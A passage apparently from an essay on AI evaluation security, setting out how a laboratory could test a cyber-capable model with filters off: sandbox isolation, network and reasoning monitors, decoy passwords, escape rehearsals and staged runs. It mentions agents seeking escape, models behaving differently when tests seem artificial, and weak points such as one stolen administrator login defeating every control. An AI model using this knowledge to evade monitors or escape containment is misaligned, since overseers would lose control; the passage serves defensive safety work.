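Isolation makes tests less realistic. An agent with no internet access can't look up instructions or download tools as a real attacker would, so the test may underestimate what the agent can do. The model may also notice the setting is artificial and behave differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a separate research priority.

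Developers can reduce the conflict by testing what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. To measure its abilities, they need to switch off the filters that block cyber work, but they can give it copies of the target software, common tools and saved web pages instead of access to strangers' servers. Testing how it behaves when it could break a rule requires a convincing setting, but developers can keep the safeguards that customers' versions will have.

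Neither test covers a stolen model with full internet access and no safeguards. Recreating that situation would be too dangerous, so developers have to estimate the risk from the two safer tests.

Testers also don't have to remove every safeguard at once. Telling an agent to attack only its assigned target should hide much less of its ability than the cyber filters would. A second model could also review only the commands aimed at anything other than that target. If testers think these safeguards lower the scores, they can run a small sample without them and compare.

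These measures conflict with mainstream research in other ways. Filtering can make some alignment training harder, secrecy can shut out independent researchers, and a slowdown can delay the models that safety researchers want to study.

### Competition for staff, money and computing time

The AI industry as a whole could afford much more security research. The 2025 expert survey identified eight areas, mostly in security engineering, that were highly important but not tractable with $10 million. If each needed $100 million, the total would be $800 million. Bengio and colleagues report that private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and $800 million is about 2.4% of that. It would still be a large sum for one company, and rivals would share some of the benefit.

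Skilled people may be harder to find than money, although the two are connected. Of the 31 survey respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities, five said the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent. Much of the other work needs specialists who probably wouldn't otherwise do alignment research, such as network engineers to remove shared services. Competition is stronger for people who can build monitors from a model's internal activity, because alignment teams want them too.

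Filters and monitors also use computing power that could train or study models. Developers publish little about how they divide it, so outsiders can't easily tell what work a safeguard displaces. But a containment failure can also disrupt research. Responding to one in July took up the time of teams across OpenAI.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each approach to alignment its own team, because nobody knows which will work. This leaves fewer people on each approach, but it protects against the shared weaknesses that Dung and Mai describe. A laboratory could use the same reasoning when choosing between adding a fourth similar monitor and running its first good shutdown drill.

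### A laboratory about to test a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that seems able to find and exploit software flaws by itself. It wants to run 1,000 tests with the cyber filters off before deciding whether to release the model. It has a month and a small security team. It would not be unusual for such a team to start with the sandbox, but two cheaper steps should come first:

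1. Agree on what stops the test. Any contact with an unapproved address should end every run, and the person who enforces this should not be responsible for finishing on time. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the threshold for reporting a danger well below the threshold for pausing. Staff would therefore report an agent that was only looking for a way out. These rules cost almost nothing, and OpenAI's decision to continue after the June alarm shows why they should come first.
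2. Check the tasks. Staff should confirm that each task has a solution and that the agent will have what it needs to reach it. They should set aside tasks that no model has solved. This has a cost, because solving one of them would be strong evidence of a new ability. The laboratory can try those later, a few at a time.
3. Close the network. Each run gets its own micro VM with read-only copies of the tools it needs, no internet access and no service that other agents can write to. The servers that hold the weights should exchange only text with the test environment and have no route to the rest of the company.
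4. Add two different alarms outside the sandbox. One watches the network and the other reads the model's reasoning. Staff can also plant fake passwords that no task requires, since an agent that tries one has almost certainly strayed. OpenAI is adding decoys of this kind.
5. Attack the setup and rehearse the shutdown. People who didn't build the environment should try to escape from it, because the builders may overlook their own mistakes.
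6. Start small. The laboratory could do 10 runs with all the usual safeguards, then 100 with only the cyber filters off, and then the rest. Staff should read the flagged transcripts before each increase.

Starting small will reveal common problems but not rare ones. If one run in 1,000 includes an escape attempt, the first 100 runs without filters have only about a 10% chance of including one, and the first 1,000 have a 63% chance. The isolation therefore has to be ready before the first run without filters.

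The plan could still have a common cause of failure. If one administrator login controls the virtual machines, the network rules and the logs, an agent that steals that login can defeat all three. Separate logins would remove this weakness with little extra work.

Some measures can wait. It is too late to filter the training data of a finished model, and nobody knows how well filtering works for cyber skills. A proof about the program that passes commands into the sandbox would be useful if the laboratory plans to run such tests regularly, but it would not reveal a forgotten network connection. Forgotten connections are the more urgent danger, so the security team should look for them first.

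If the model can exploit flaws by itself, the laboratory should strengthen the protection of its weights and give vetted defenders access before the public. If the month ends before the isolation is ready, the laboratory should postpone the runs without filters. It could still test the model with the filters on, but good results alone would not justify a release, because they would show little about what the model could do for someone who got past the filters.
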